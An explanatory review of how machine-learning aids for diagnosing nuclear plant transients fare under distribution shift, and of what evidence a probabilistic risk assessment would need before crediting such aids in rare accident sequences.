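# Distribution shift in rare nuclear plant transients and the risk credit given to AI tools

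## Plant transients, risk models and what it means to credit an aid

A nuclear power plant runs steadily most of the time. A transient is any departure from that steady state, from a routine change of power to an accident that melts fuel. Researchers have built machine-learning systems, here called AI aids, that use instrument readings during a transient to produce a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommended action. Safety analysts estimate a plant's risk with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists accident sequences and estimates how often each occurs and with what consequence. If someone argues that an aid makes a plant safer and that the PRA should reflect this, the aid's performance in rare accidents matters a great deal, but its developers have almost no real data on such accidents.

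A Korean experiment shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) trained neural networks to identify accidents at a simulated pressurised water reactor, a type in which hot water under pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. They trained some of the networks on only two kinds of accident, breaks in the pipes that carry the reactor's coolant and ruptures of the thin tubes inside a steam generator. These networks classified every test case of those two kinds correctly. The researchers then tested them on a third kind, a break in a main steam line, which they had left out of the training data.

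An ordinary classifier of this kind has no output for "none of these". It divides 100% confidence among the accidents in its training set, and Kim and colleagues note that a neural network often puts nearly all of it on one. They added a test for unfamiliar inputs. The weakest version caught 37.77% of the steam line breaks, and the classifier labelled the other 62% or so as a coolant pipe break or a tube rupture. Two other versions, which differed only in a mathematical function inside the network, caught 89.38% and 99.06%.

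This kind of overconfident labelling is common. *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* (2023) attributes it to the assumption, built into most deep-learning classifiers, that every input belongs to a known class. An unfamiliar accident can also make the diagnosis unstable. In *An accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification*, Yang and Kim (2019) trained a network on 40 coolant-loss runs and 12 tube-rupture runs. When they gave it a steam line break, its diagnosis kept changing as the accident unfolded. This is arguably less dangerous than a confident wrong label, because operators can more easily see that something is wrong.

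### Transients and how often they happen

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts plant states by severity. Normal operation includes planned load changes. Anticipated operational occurrences are upsets expected during a plant's lifetime, such as a turbine trip. Engineers sized the safety systems to handle design-basis accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe. More severe conditions fall outside the original design basis, and the worst of these are severe accidents, in which the core melts.

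*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023), prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, counts the unplanned events that force American reactors to shut down. It gives rates per reactor critical year, which is one reactor running for 8,760 hours. Large pipe breaks are too rare to count, so Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Data Sheet* (2007) uses estimates from a panel of experts, who combined service history with calculations of how pipes crack. A separate table from the laboratory covers steam line breaks between 1988 and 2015.

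| Event at a pressurised water reactor | Mean frequency per reactor critical year | Roughly once per reactor in | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient (a shutdown that leaves the cooling systems unaffected) | 0.43 | 2.3 years | 126 events |
| Loss of offsite power (all reactor types) | 0.029 | 34 years | 32 events |
| Steam line break outside the containment building | 0.0063 | 160 years | 10 events |
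| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.0018 | 560 years | 3 events |
| Medium coolant pipe break (2 to 6 inches) | 0.0005 | 2,000 years | expert judgement |
| Large coolant pipe break (over 6 inches) | 0.0000012 | 830,000 years | expert judgement |

General transients are more than 300,000 times as frequent as large pipe breaks. Of the 41 events that Johnson and Ma list for the American fleet in 2022, 34 were general transients, and none was a tube rupture or even a very small coolant leak. An aid installed in a real control room would therefore build up its record almost entirely on the mildest events. The table also shows that steam line breaks, which were missing from the Korean training data, have been more common at American plants than tube ruptures, though a recorded break may be far smaller than a simulated one.

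### How a risk model counts accidents

A PRA starts from an initiating event, a plant upset that could lead to harm if nothing stopped it. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the tools that come next. An event tree maps the plant's possible responses. It branches on whether each safety system works and whether the operators do what they should, and each path through the tree is one accident sequence. A fault tree shows which combinations of failed parts would disable a single system. Human reliability analysis estimates the human error probability, the chance that operators fail a required action in a given sequence. Analysts base this estimate on the crew's training, the procedures and the conditions the crew would face.

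The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure in the sequence. Adding the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damaged fuel gives the core damage frequency, the main result of what the NRC calls a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the harm to health and property.

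The example below is a simplified tube rupture sequence. Only the first number comes from data, and the others are round figures chosen for illustration.

1. A steam generator tube ruptures, and reactor coolant leaks into the steam circuit. Frequency: 0.0018 per reactor critical year.
2. The reactor shuts down and the emergency pumps start, as they nearly always do. Probability: close to 1.
3. The crew fails to recognise the rupture, isolate the damaged generator and stop the leak in time. Human error probability: 0.01.
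4. The backup water supply fails, so nothing replaces the lost coolant. Probability: 0.01.

The last figure would come from a fault tree. Suppose the backup has two pumps that each fail 5% of the time, and both draw through one valve that sticks 0.75% of the time. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Adding the valve gives 0.0025 + 0.0075 = 0.01. The shared valve contributes three times as much to this total as the pumps do, which is why analysts look hard for single faults that disable several components at once.

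The sequence as a whole then has a frequency of

0.0018 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor critical year,

or about once in 5.6 million years of operation.

### What credit means

In a PRA, credit is a reduction in estimated risk made because a system or action is expected to work. The sequence above already includes credit for the crew. Without it, the crew's error probability would be 1, and the sequence's estimated frequency would be a hundred times higher.

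Now suppose that the plant installs a diagnosis aid, and its owner argues that with the aid's help the crew would fail only twice in a thousand tube ruptures. The human error probability drops from 0.01 to 0.002 and the sequence becomes

0.0018 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor critical year.

The frequency of the sequence falls by a factor of five. The plant's total core damage frequency falls by much less because the other sequences don't change. If the total was 10⁻⁵ to begin with, it falls by about 1.4%. An aid that helped in many sequences would receive more risk credit, but the owner would have to justify the credit for each one.

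The arithmetic is simple, but the 0.002 is hard to justify. For a pump or a valve, the analyst can use operating records. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) compiles such records for American plants, mostly from 2006 to 2020, and the NRC's own plant risk models use the results as inputs. An aid that has never been used in a control room has no such record, so the analyst needs other evidence.

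Splitting the error probability in two shows what that evidence would have to cover:

P(crew fails) = P(aid right) × P(crew fails if aid right) + P(aid wrong) × P(crew fails if aid wrong).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crew with a correct diagnosis on the screen fails once in 1,000 cases, and a crew with a wrong one fails once in 20, because a confident wrong answer delays the crew. If the aid is right in 98% of tube ruptures, the crew's failure probability is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05, which is almost exactly 0.002. If the aid is right in only 80%, the probability is 0.0108, and the crew would have done slightly better without it.

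So the owner needs to know how often the aid is right in this specific sequence, with the sensor faults and equipment failures that may come with it, not just on average over all transients. The owner also needs to know how real crews behave when the aid is right and when it is wrong, which requires simulator trials in which it sometimes misleads them. The aid may also tend to go wrong in the same confusing cases that an unaided crew gets wrong. If so, it helps least when the crew most needs it, and a crew failure rate measured on easy cases will be too low.

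### What AI aids do, and which of them are in use

The most familiar kind of aid diagnoses accidents. It takes a stretch of instrument readings and returns the name of an accident, as in the Korean experiment. Other aids estimate quantities that no instrument measures, or forecast how the plant's condition will change. Some rank the actions operators could take, and in a few proposals the software would act on its own.

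*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (2020) describes a demonstration system that does several of these jobs together, using a simulated model of EBR-II, an experimental reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In the test scenario, one of the reactor's two main coolant pumps slows to half speed over 50 seconds. A small neural network uses sodium temperatures at three places in the reactor to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators cannot observe. A second network predicts how hot the fuel will get under each possible speed-up of the other pump, and the system recommends a speed that keeps the temperature within limits. The developers trained the system on 1,024 simulated transients. They made the conditions easy by assuming negligible sensor error and pausing the simulator while the software computed. The recommendations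 were sound in the scenario the system was trained for, but in severe scenarios outside the training data, it often predicted a safe outcome when the true one was unsafe.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) grades such systems by how much they leave to people. At the lowest level, AI offers insight that does not affect plant safety or control. At the second, it makes recommendations that a person vets and carries out, and most of the aids discussed here belong at this level. Systems at the third level operate the plant under human supervision, and those at the highest level operate it alone. The plan also distinguishes autonomy from automation. The automatic shutdown that every reactor already has is an example of automation, since it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance and acts when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. In an autonomous system, training on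 data determines when the system acts and what it does.

Nuclear companies in 2026 use AI mostly away from the control room. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) distinguishes uses outside the control loop from uses inside it. The loop consists of the functions, operators included, that directly influence the plant's state in real time. Outside the loop, plants use machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, and engineers have used language models quite extensively to search reports of past events. The people who read those outputs have time to check them. Inside the loop, Bye discusses using AI to filter alarms and diagnose the plant's state as possibilities that still raise open questions, and wants any such design tested in simulated conditions first.

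*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a tool that is closer to control-room use than most. It is a diagnosis screen designed to run within a commercial plant's control system, in the format of the existing displays. The screen shows several candidate diagnoses, with a confidence level and the evidence for each, and the time left before the reactor trips. Cho and Lee have yet to test it with operators on a simulator. They list several barriers to field use, including faulty instruments, differences between simulators and real plants, and unpredictable behaviour in scenarios outside the training data.

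### Training, testing and distribution shift

Developers train a machine-learning model on many examples with known answers instead of writing its rules themselves. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. Developers usually keep some examples out of training. They use a validation set to choose between versions of the model and a test set to score the final one. A good test score is evidence that the model generalises, meaning it gives right answers on cases it was not trained on.

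The score's value depends on where the held-back cases come from. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) is typical. Its developers simulated steady operation and three design-basis accidents, all at 100% power, with 20 rupture sizes for each accident. They split the results 6:2:2 into training, validation and test sets. The test set can therefore show how the model performs on other full-power runs of the same accidents, but not how it performs at half power or on a fourth kind of accident.

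Kim and colleagues made their 930 samples of coolant pipe breaks by cutting just 30 simulated breaks into five-minute pieces that start ten seconds apart, so neighbouring pieces are nearly identical. They split the data 70/15/15 by piece. Unless they kept all the pieces from each run together, which they do not mention doing, many test pieces have a near twin in the training set, so a score of 100% is less surprising.

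Neural networks are much better at handling cases that fall between their training examples than cases that fall outside them, as the Korean team also points out. In *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, a broad review of a neighbouring field, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that models need to generalise better.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and the conditions it is used in. They may differ in the kind of accident, the state of the plant or its sensors, or how often each situation occurs. A model with an excellent test score can still fail under such a shift, because the test set shares the conditions of the training set.

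An analyst who wants to replace 0.01 with 0.002 is making a claim about how a crew will perform with the aid in a real plant, during an accident that may never have happened there. The two main ways developers contain the risk are a detector that rejects inputs or predictions the model cannot be trusted with, and a fallback for the crew to use after a rejection. Both can also fail, and it is still an open problem whether anyone can measure the combined performance of the aid, detector, fallback and crew accurately enough, in the accident sequences that matter, to justify credit in a PRA.

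## Where training data come from and how accident conditions differ

Serious accidents are too rare to provide enough training data, and no operator would stage one in a working plant. Developers instead use data from plant records, simulators, and batch runs of system codes, the physics programs engineers use for safety analysis. Each source leaves out part of what a crew would face in a rare accident.

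### Plant records, simulators and system codes

Plant records reflect real noise, ageing equipment and the habits of real crews. But nuclear plants have nearly always run at or near full power (Farber, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2023, *Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions*), so the records hold little data from reduced power and almost none from serious accidents. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) reports a test on real plant data, but those data come from one specific fault case, and the study's accident data come from a simulator.

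Simulators range from full-scope replicas of one plant's control room, used to train crews, to desktop programs. A researcher can choose which accident to simulate and knows the correct label for every run. Kim and Zhang (2025), in *A Robust Anomaly Detection System for Nuclear Power Plants*, used simulated readings from 239 sensors to compare detection at different levels of malfunction, which they could hardly have done with the few malfunctions in real records. But a simulator offers only the malfunctions its builders programmed, and the faster ones simplify the physics. *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (2020) used a compact Korean simulator that quickly generates 2,217 variables but models the plant in one dimension and cannot reproduce every accident phenomenon. The researchers kept 41 of the variables and recorded 900 seconds of each accident, so a model trained on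 those data has no examples of what happens after the first 15 minutes.

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a network on part of a batch of 11,000 accident simulations from the system code MAAP. Each run covers 72 hours at a Korean OPR1000 reactor and begins with a total loss of the component cooling water system, which cools pumps and other safety equipment. The runs differ in which equipment keeps working and when the operators take emergency measures, such as pumping in water from outside. The batch varies widely within this one kind of accident but includes no other initiating event or plant. The developers chose ten quantities that operators can see in the control room, but the values come from the code and lack the errors of real instruments.

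### Three ways the data can change

Let x stand for the instrument readings and y for the correct answer, such as the name of the accident. The training data have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x).

The first factor, p(x), describes how often each set of readings occurs. The second, p(y|x), describes what a given set of readings means.

If only p(x) changes, which statisticians call covariate shift, the aid receives readings that were rare or absent in training, but the relationship between readings and answers still holds. If p(y|x) changes, the same readings have a different correct answer. A new class is a value of y that is absent from the training labels.

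A detector that uses only the readings can detect a change in p(x), but not a change in p(y|x) alone, because the distribution of readings stays the same. If only the relative frequency of the accidents changes, both p(x) and p(y|x) usually change, because readings that fit two accidents are now more likely to come from the one that has become more common.

### Kinds of shift in a plant

**Familiar variables in new ranges.** When a plant drops to half power, its sensors give readings that the training data rarely or never contained. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* (Stefenon and Yow, 2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which networks trained at a single power level generalised poorly to others. Adding artificially disturbed copies of the training data helped. Whether this is pure covariate shift depends on the model's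 inputs. A low steam flow may indicate a fault at full power but be normal at half power, so if the inputs don't include the power level, p(y|x) changes too.

Kim and colleagues left the steam line break out of their training data, so it is a new class for their model, though its readings may still overlap with those of accidents in the training data.

**Compound faults.** At Three Mile Island in 1979, a fairly minor malfunction in the secondary cooling circuit triggered an automatic reactor shutdown, then a relief valve failed to close and let coolant drain away. Training data limited to single faults might include both events but never one following the other. Such combinations are the central case for a PRA, and their number grows quickly. Seventeen initiating events and ten pieces of equipment that each either work or fail give 17 × 2¹⁰ = 17,408 cases, without varying the timing or size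 of the fault.

**Operator actions.** Before the tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the crew of Unit 1 started and stopped a cooling system by hand to keep the reactor vessel from cooling by more than 55 °C an hour. The pressure in the vessel fell when they started the system and rose when they stopped it. A model trained on runs without operators could mistake each drop in pressure for a new fault. If the crew follows an AI aid's advice, the accident may also take a course that does not appear in the training data.

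**Failed or drifting sensors.** The instruments at Three Mile Island did not show the open valve, and the Fukushima accident damaged so much monitoring equipment that few measurements exist. A faulty sensor can change p(y|x), because the same reading now accompanies a different plant state. Stefenon and Yow imitated sensor faults by copying readings from simulated malfunctions into data from normal operation, so that some variables contradicted others. Their network's accuracy averaged above 0.96 over 50 trials. The paper's full title describes the method as robust to sensor drift, but they acknowledge that the copied readings are not meant to model gradual drift or calibration bias. Real drift is probably harder to detect, because the sensors contradict each other only slightly at first.

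Two reactors of the same type can differ in the normal value of a reading, how far it moves in an upset and how fast it recovers. In *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends*, Cho and Lee warn that such differences may degrade a diagnosis model trained on a simulator. They propose replacing exact values with degrees of "decreasing", "steady" and "increasing", which should carry over better from simulator to plant, but the model loses some information about size.

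### The public accident data set

For years most research groups trained and tested on private simulator runs, so nobody could compare their scores. In *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2022) released a shared alternative, the Nuclear Power Plant Accident Data set (NPPAD). They wrote scripts to operate the desktop simulator PCTRAN and produced 1,217 runs of a pressurised water reactor with three coolant loops. Every accident starts 20 seconds into operation at 100% power. PCTRAN then records the plant's state every 10 seconds, for a little over an hour on average.

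The data set has 18 categories, one of them normal operation. The run counts below come from *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems* (Aseeri, 2026), which uses the data to test a detector for unfamiliar accidents.

| NPPAD categories | Runs |
|---|---|
| Coolant pipe break (hot leg; cold leg), steam line break (inside; outside containment), tube rupture (generator A; generator B), feedwater line break | about 700 in all |
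| Letdown line break (a pipe that draws off coolant for treatment) | 101 |
| Moderator dilution (water without boron enters the coolant) | 100 |
| Control rod withdrawal | 100 |
| Load rejection (the turbine suddenly loses demand) | 99 |
| Control rod insertion | 82 |
| Turbine trip, loss of AC power, loss of coolant flow, upset without automatic shutdown, spark for a hydrogen burn, normal operation | 1 each |

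Six categories have a single run. A developer can use that run for training or testing, but not both, and one success or failure provides almost no information about a detection rate. Two of the six, turbine trip and loss of AC power, resemble events that happen fairly often at real plants. The labels can also be ambiguous. Aseeri lists the category SP as seizure of a primary pump, whereas Qi and colleagues define it as the presence of a spark for a hydrogen burn.

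In the large categories, the runs differ mainly in one number, the severity, which for a coolant pipe break is the area of the hole as a percentage of 100 square centimetres. A round hole of that area is about 4.4 inches across, so the large breaks in the American frequency table, those over 6 inches, appear to be missing.

The more serious gap for risk analysis is that NPPAD leaves out accidents in which a safety system also fails, which Qi and colleagues say are too numerous to cover. It therefore has few if any of the sequences that dominate a PRA, apart from a single run in which the reactor fails to shut down. Good performance on NPPAD is evidence that a tool can recognise an initiating event at full power while the safety systems work.

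The evidence that PCTRAN matches reality is also fairly limited for this purpose. Qi and colleagues compared it with the accident at Fukushima Unit 1, using assumed boundary conditions and the few measurements that survived, and the curves agreed. But that unit was a boiling water reactor, while the data set is for a pressurised water reactor. For the latter, they checked simulations of a load rejection and a large pipe break against the behaviour expected from physics, and cited an earlier simulation of Three Mile Island.

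### Anomaly detection when the power changes

The Idaho National Laboratory study by Farber and colleagues deals with a plant running below full power, a much milder shift than an accident. Anomaly detectors look for small signs that equipment is going wrong. A common design predicts each sensor's reading from all the others and raises an alarm when the error is too large. This can work well at full power, where data are plentiful. When the power falls, the relationships among the sensors change, the errors grow and the detector raises false alarms. Current practice is to switch the detector off below some power level, so it misses any real fault that occurs during the transient.

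Farber and colleagues considered continually retraining the detector on recent data as a remedy but decided against it, partly because a slowly growing fault would enter the training data and come to look normal. They tested several other approaches, two of which are especially instructive.

The covariate-shift correction gives rare training samples more weight:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x).

Here p_train is the distribution of the training data, which the method estimates from the samples, and p_use is the distribution the detector will meet. Since nobody knows p_use in advance, the method assumes that all conditions are equally likely, which simplifies the weight to 1/p_train(x). In one example, transient samples made up 1% of the data and received 5.4% of the weight. The method can only amplify existing samples, so it cannot compensate for conditions that are missing from the training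 data.

The multiple-models method splits the prediction in two. One model, M_F, learns from the full-power data how the sensors normally move together. Subtracting its predictions from the transient readings leaves the part that the full-power relationships do not explain, and a second model, M_T, learns that remainder. The combined prediction is

x̂ = M_F(x) + M_T(x − M_F(x)).

The second model has less to learn, so in principle it needs less data.

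Farber and colleagues tested this on simulated springs, weights and dampers, not plant data. They connected four weights in a row. Holding one weight still represented full power, and releasing it represented a transient. The detectors could train on one year of "full power" and between 0.1% and 100% of a year of "transient". They were then tested on eight more years of "transient" with faults inserted. The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faulty samples caught. Random guessing scores about 0.2. A perfect 1.0 was impossible because each fault started at zero and grew slowly.

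| System and detector | Score with very little transient data | Effect of more transient data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system, trained on transient data only | about 0.2 | just over 0.8 after 1–2% of the year |
| Linear system, ordinary training on both kinds of data | 0.4 to 0.55 | about 0.8 at roughly 1% |
| Linear system, covariate-shift correction or multiple models | about 0.8 | little change |
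| Nonlinear system, nonlinear prediction models | about 0.2 | no real gain until about 10%; most then reach roughly 0.8 |
| Nonlinear system, linear prediction models trained on both kinds of data | 0.4 to 0.5 | slight gain |

On the linear system, both special methods reached about their best performance with only 0.1% of the transient year, less than nine hours of data. But principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which readings vary together, did just as well when trained on both kinds of data without any special correction.

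The nonlinear results are more relevant to a reactor, where water boils and valves open at set pressures. The nonlinear models, including neural networks, needed about five weeks of transient data before they beat guessing, and no plant has that much data from any serious accident. The test system was also not strongly nonlinear. Its two versions measured 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale where 0 means a linear model explains everything and 1 means it explains nothing.

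Yun, Jiang and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier study, continued this work in *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients* (2025). Their method carries over only a selected part of the patterns learned at full power. It outperformed two other transfer methods across different shares of transient data, though again only on synthetic data. Both studies test ways to get more out of a small sample of the new condition, and neither shows what a detector would do in a kind of accident for which it has no sample.

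### Attempts to widen the training data

**Sampling from a PRA.** If training sets omit important accident sequences, a developer can take them from a PRA. This is the most direct way to address the problem of compound faults. Jeong and colleagues partly took this approach. They chose the loss of component cooling water because a Level 2 PRA had reported a high frequency of plant damage for it, and their runs combine that event with equipment failures and with operator actions at varying times.

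Simulation is also slow. NPPAD's 1,217 runs took more than 1,350 hours on a desktop computer. At that speed, the 17,408 combinations in the earlier example would take over two years, even with only one severity and one timing for each. Running them in parallel on many computers would shorten this, but every extra choice of timing multiplies the total.

Jeong and colleagues held back 1,100 runs for testing. The scenarios were new to the model but all began with the same initiating event, and the model's forecasts still failed badly in about 4% of the runs. A PRA also lists only the sequences its analysts thought of, so sampling from it cannot produce an accident that nobody foresaw.

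**Transfer between plants.** Transfer learning applies what a model has learned in one setting, the source, to another, the target. Wood, Montana and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation for Fault Detection in Civil Nuclear Plants*, built three physics models that behave differently. The first supplied labelled runs of normal operation and of coolant pipe breaks. The other two stood in for real plants and supplied only normal data for training. The trained system could still detect pipe breaks in the stand-in plants. Most plant owners are in a similar position, with plenty of normal records and no accident data. But the system had learned about pipe breaks from the source model, so the test does not show whether it could detect a new kind of accident.

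Liu, Hu and Liu (2025), in *A Fault Diagnosis Framework for Pressurized Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants*, moved a diagnosis model from NPPAD to simulated runs of another reactor design, the AP1000. Their method raised accuracy across five design-basis accidents from 72.5% to 80.5%, leaving about one diagnosis in five wrong. PCTRAN generated both datasets, so any error in how it simulates real plants could be present in both and would not lower the score.

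Real plant data can lack known answers to check a model against. Papaoikonomou and colleagues, who used deep learning to locate disturbances in a reactor core, adapted a network from simulated detector readings to real ones. Nobody knew the true disturbances in the real readings, so the team could align the two sets of data but could not score the network's conclusions about the plant.

**Physics-informed models.** A physics-informed network learns from examples but also pays a penalty during training whenever its output violates a known equation. PCTRAN, for instance, calculates the neutron density n in the core from

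dn/dt = ((ρ − β)/l) n + λC,

where ρ measures how far the chain reaction is from balance, β is the fraction of neutrons that appear with a delay, l is the neutron lifetime, and C is the amount of material that will release delayed neutrons, which decays at rate λ. A developer can add the squared difference between the two sides of this equation to the training error. The attraction is that this penalty needs no measured data, so it can guide the network in conditions that no training run covers.

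The guidance is limited by the equation, which treats the whole core as a single point and does not model a stuck valve or a crew that stops a pump. Zhang and colleagues' review of reactor physics lists physics-informed networks that solve this kind of equation, and one that uses transfer learning to predict reactor transients. For fault diagnosis, much of the evidence comes from other machines. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) describes work by Pettorossi and colleagues on fuel cells, in which a model that combined simulated and real data beat one trained on real data alone. Its advantage grew as real data became scarcer. That is encouraging for faults with few examples, but the comparison provides little evidence about faults with none.

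**Broadly pretrained models.** Another hope is that a model trained on very varied data will handle new situations without retraining. The best result so far for compound faults comes from power grids. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) tested a pretrained transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a standard test grid with two or three simultaneous faults, none of which appeared in its training data. The prediction errors of two older networks grew about 13-fold and 30-fold compared with single faults. On the unstable cases, the pretrained model's error rose by less than 0.01. This would matter a great deal if it carried over to reactors, because PRA sequences also combine faults. But a double fault in a grid combines familiar parts under well-understood equations, whereas a severe accident can change the plant itself, for example by melting the core.

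*S2S-FDD* (2026) instead uses a language model, and can diagnose a fault without training examples of it. It turns sensor readings from industrial equipment into written descriptions of trends and deviations, which the model interprets with the help of past maintenance records. A nuclear version could draw on procedures and accident analyses, which exist even for accidents that have never happened, but it would have no operating history of those accidents.

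Results from industrial robots are less hopeful. *FactoryNet* (2026), which presents a large data set for pretraining industrial models, reports that detectors worked on the types of fault in their training data but were close to chance on other types. Detectors trained on an uncalibrated simulator did not transfer to real robots. The researchers then calibrated the simulator for one fault on one robot, a change in the load it carried. On real motor current, this raised the score of a detector trained only on simulation from 0.61 to between 0.91 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the calibration used real recordings of that same fault, and no such recordings exist for a large coolant pipe break.

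## Why average accuracy says little about rare accident sequences

Developers usually report an AI tool's accuracy as a single average over a test set. That average depends on which transients they include and how many of each. The public accident data set consists mostly of rare accidents, whereas a test set that matched how often transients occur at real plants would consist almost entirely of mild upsets. Neither mix reflects how much each transient contributes to the risk of core damage.

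### Two averages of the same errors

Divide the transients into kinds of situation, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let tᵢ be the share of the test set that belongs to situation i, and eᵢ the aid's error rate there, meaning the fraction of cases it gets wrong. (For an aid that forecasts a temperature, "wrong" can mean that the forecast misses by more than a set tolerance.) The average test error is

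E_test = Σ tᵢ eᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over all the situations.

A risk analyst wants to know how much core damage the errors would cause. Let fᵢ be the frequency of situation i per reactor year. Let dᵢ be the amount by which a wrong output, compared with a right one, raises the probability of core damage in that situation. The aid's errors then add Σ fᵢ dᵢ eᵢ to the core damage frequency. An aid that was always wrong would add Σ fᵢ dᵢ. Dividing one by the other gives the risk-weighted error:

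E_risk = Σ rᵢ eᵢ, with rᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ.

The weight rᵢ is situation i's share of the risk in which the aid matters, and j runs over all the situations. Both averages use the same errors eᵢ and differ only in their weights.

The earlier tube rupture example shows how large the difference can be. In it, a wrong diagnosis raised the crew's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.05, and the backup water supply failed once in 100, so d is (0.05 − 0.001) × 0.01 = 0.00049. General transients are about 240 times as frequent, but they would still get less weight than tube ruptures if a wrong diagnosis in a general transient raised the chance of core damage by less than about two in a million.

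Now suppose a developer tests an aid on 10,000 simulated transients. Of these, 9,900 are common, and the aid gets 0.1% of them wrong. The other 100 come from rare sequences, and it gets 40% of those wrong. That makes 9.9 + 40 = 49.9 errors, an average test error of about 0.5%. If the rare sequences carry 80% of the risk in which the aid matters, the risk-weighted error is

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.3202,

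or about 32%.

A developer who picks the version of this aid with the best average score can end up with the more dangerous one. If retraining eliminates the aid's errors on common transients but makes it get 45% of the rare ones wrong, the average error falls to 0.45% while the risk-weighted error rises to 36%.

Nobody knows the weights precisely, but developers could still help by publishing the error rate for each sequence and the number of independent runs used to estimate it. An analyst could then apply the weights that a particular plant's PRA supports.

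### How many tests a claim needs

Engineers have faced a similar problem with automatic shutdown systems, which also sit idle until something goes wrong. They measure such a system by its probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any event that requires it to act. If that probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

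p₉₅ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. If the true failure probability were higher than this, n straight successes would have less than a 5% chance of happening. It takes 2,995 tests without a failure to support a claim of 0.001, and 29,956 to support 0.0001.

Bye contrasts the 94% correct answers that AI engineers talk about with nuclear process control, which needs failure rates of around one in a million. An advisory aid may not need a rate that low. In the tube rupture example, being right 98% of the time was enough for the aid to reduce crew error fivefold. Supporting an error rate of 2% in that one sequence takes 149 tests without a failure, or 236 with one failure. A simulator can produce that many runs fairly quickly, so the harder part is making sure they are valid evidence of how the aid would perform in a real accident.

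Test cases must be independent to count separately toward a bound on an aid's error rate. Kim and colleagues cut 30 simulated pipe breaks into 930 overlapping pieces. If an aid passed all 930 and they were independent, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.3%. If they were counted as 30 separate breaks, the upper bound would be 9.5%. The aid also has to stay the same, since retraining produces a new model and the count of passed tests starts again.

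The tests must also follow the demand profile, the relative frequencies of the situations in which the system has to work. Otherwise the bound applies to a mix of events that will never occur at the plant. But a test campaign that followed the American event frequencies given earlier would include a large coolant pipe break only about once in 390,000 tests. An aid could pass 29,956 such tests without being tested on one, and the bound of 0.0001 would then be correct for the average demand but nearly useless for that accident. To justify credit in a particular sequence, the analyst needs a separate set of tests that covers the variety within that sequence.

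### The Brookhaven test of a protection system

The most direct attempt to take a demand profile from a PRA concerns conventional software. Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a method for the NRC and worked with Idaho National Laboratory to try it on Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial. The system under test controls a loop of pressurised water that runs through the reactor core and holds experiments. It also triggers a reactor shutdown if the water's flow, pressure or temperature crosses a fixed limit.

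The team started from the part of the reactor's PRA that lists what can go wrong in the loop. The list consists of cutsets, minimal combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. The 200 most frequent cutsets made up 99% of the expected demands on the system, which total about one a year. A script drew 10,000 samples from the list, choosing each cutset in proportion to its frequency.

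A cutset may specify that a valve closes but not how fast, so the team wrote 13 small probability models to fill in such details. For instance, the flow control valve takes between 15 and 45 seconds to close, with every value equally likely. The system code RELAP5 then calculated how the loop would behave in each of the 10,000 cases. A test computer turned the results into electrical signals like those from real sensors and fed them to a copy of the control system that ran the same software as the reactor. A test succeeded if the shutdown signal came within a set time window, which closed half a second after three consecutive readings had crossed a limit.

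Chu and colleagues counted no failures in 10,000 tests. They used Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing belief before the test, and updates it with the results. With a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average estimate after n successes and no failures is 1/(n + 2), here about 0.0001. The 95% upper bound is 0.0003, matching the formula above.

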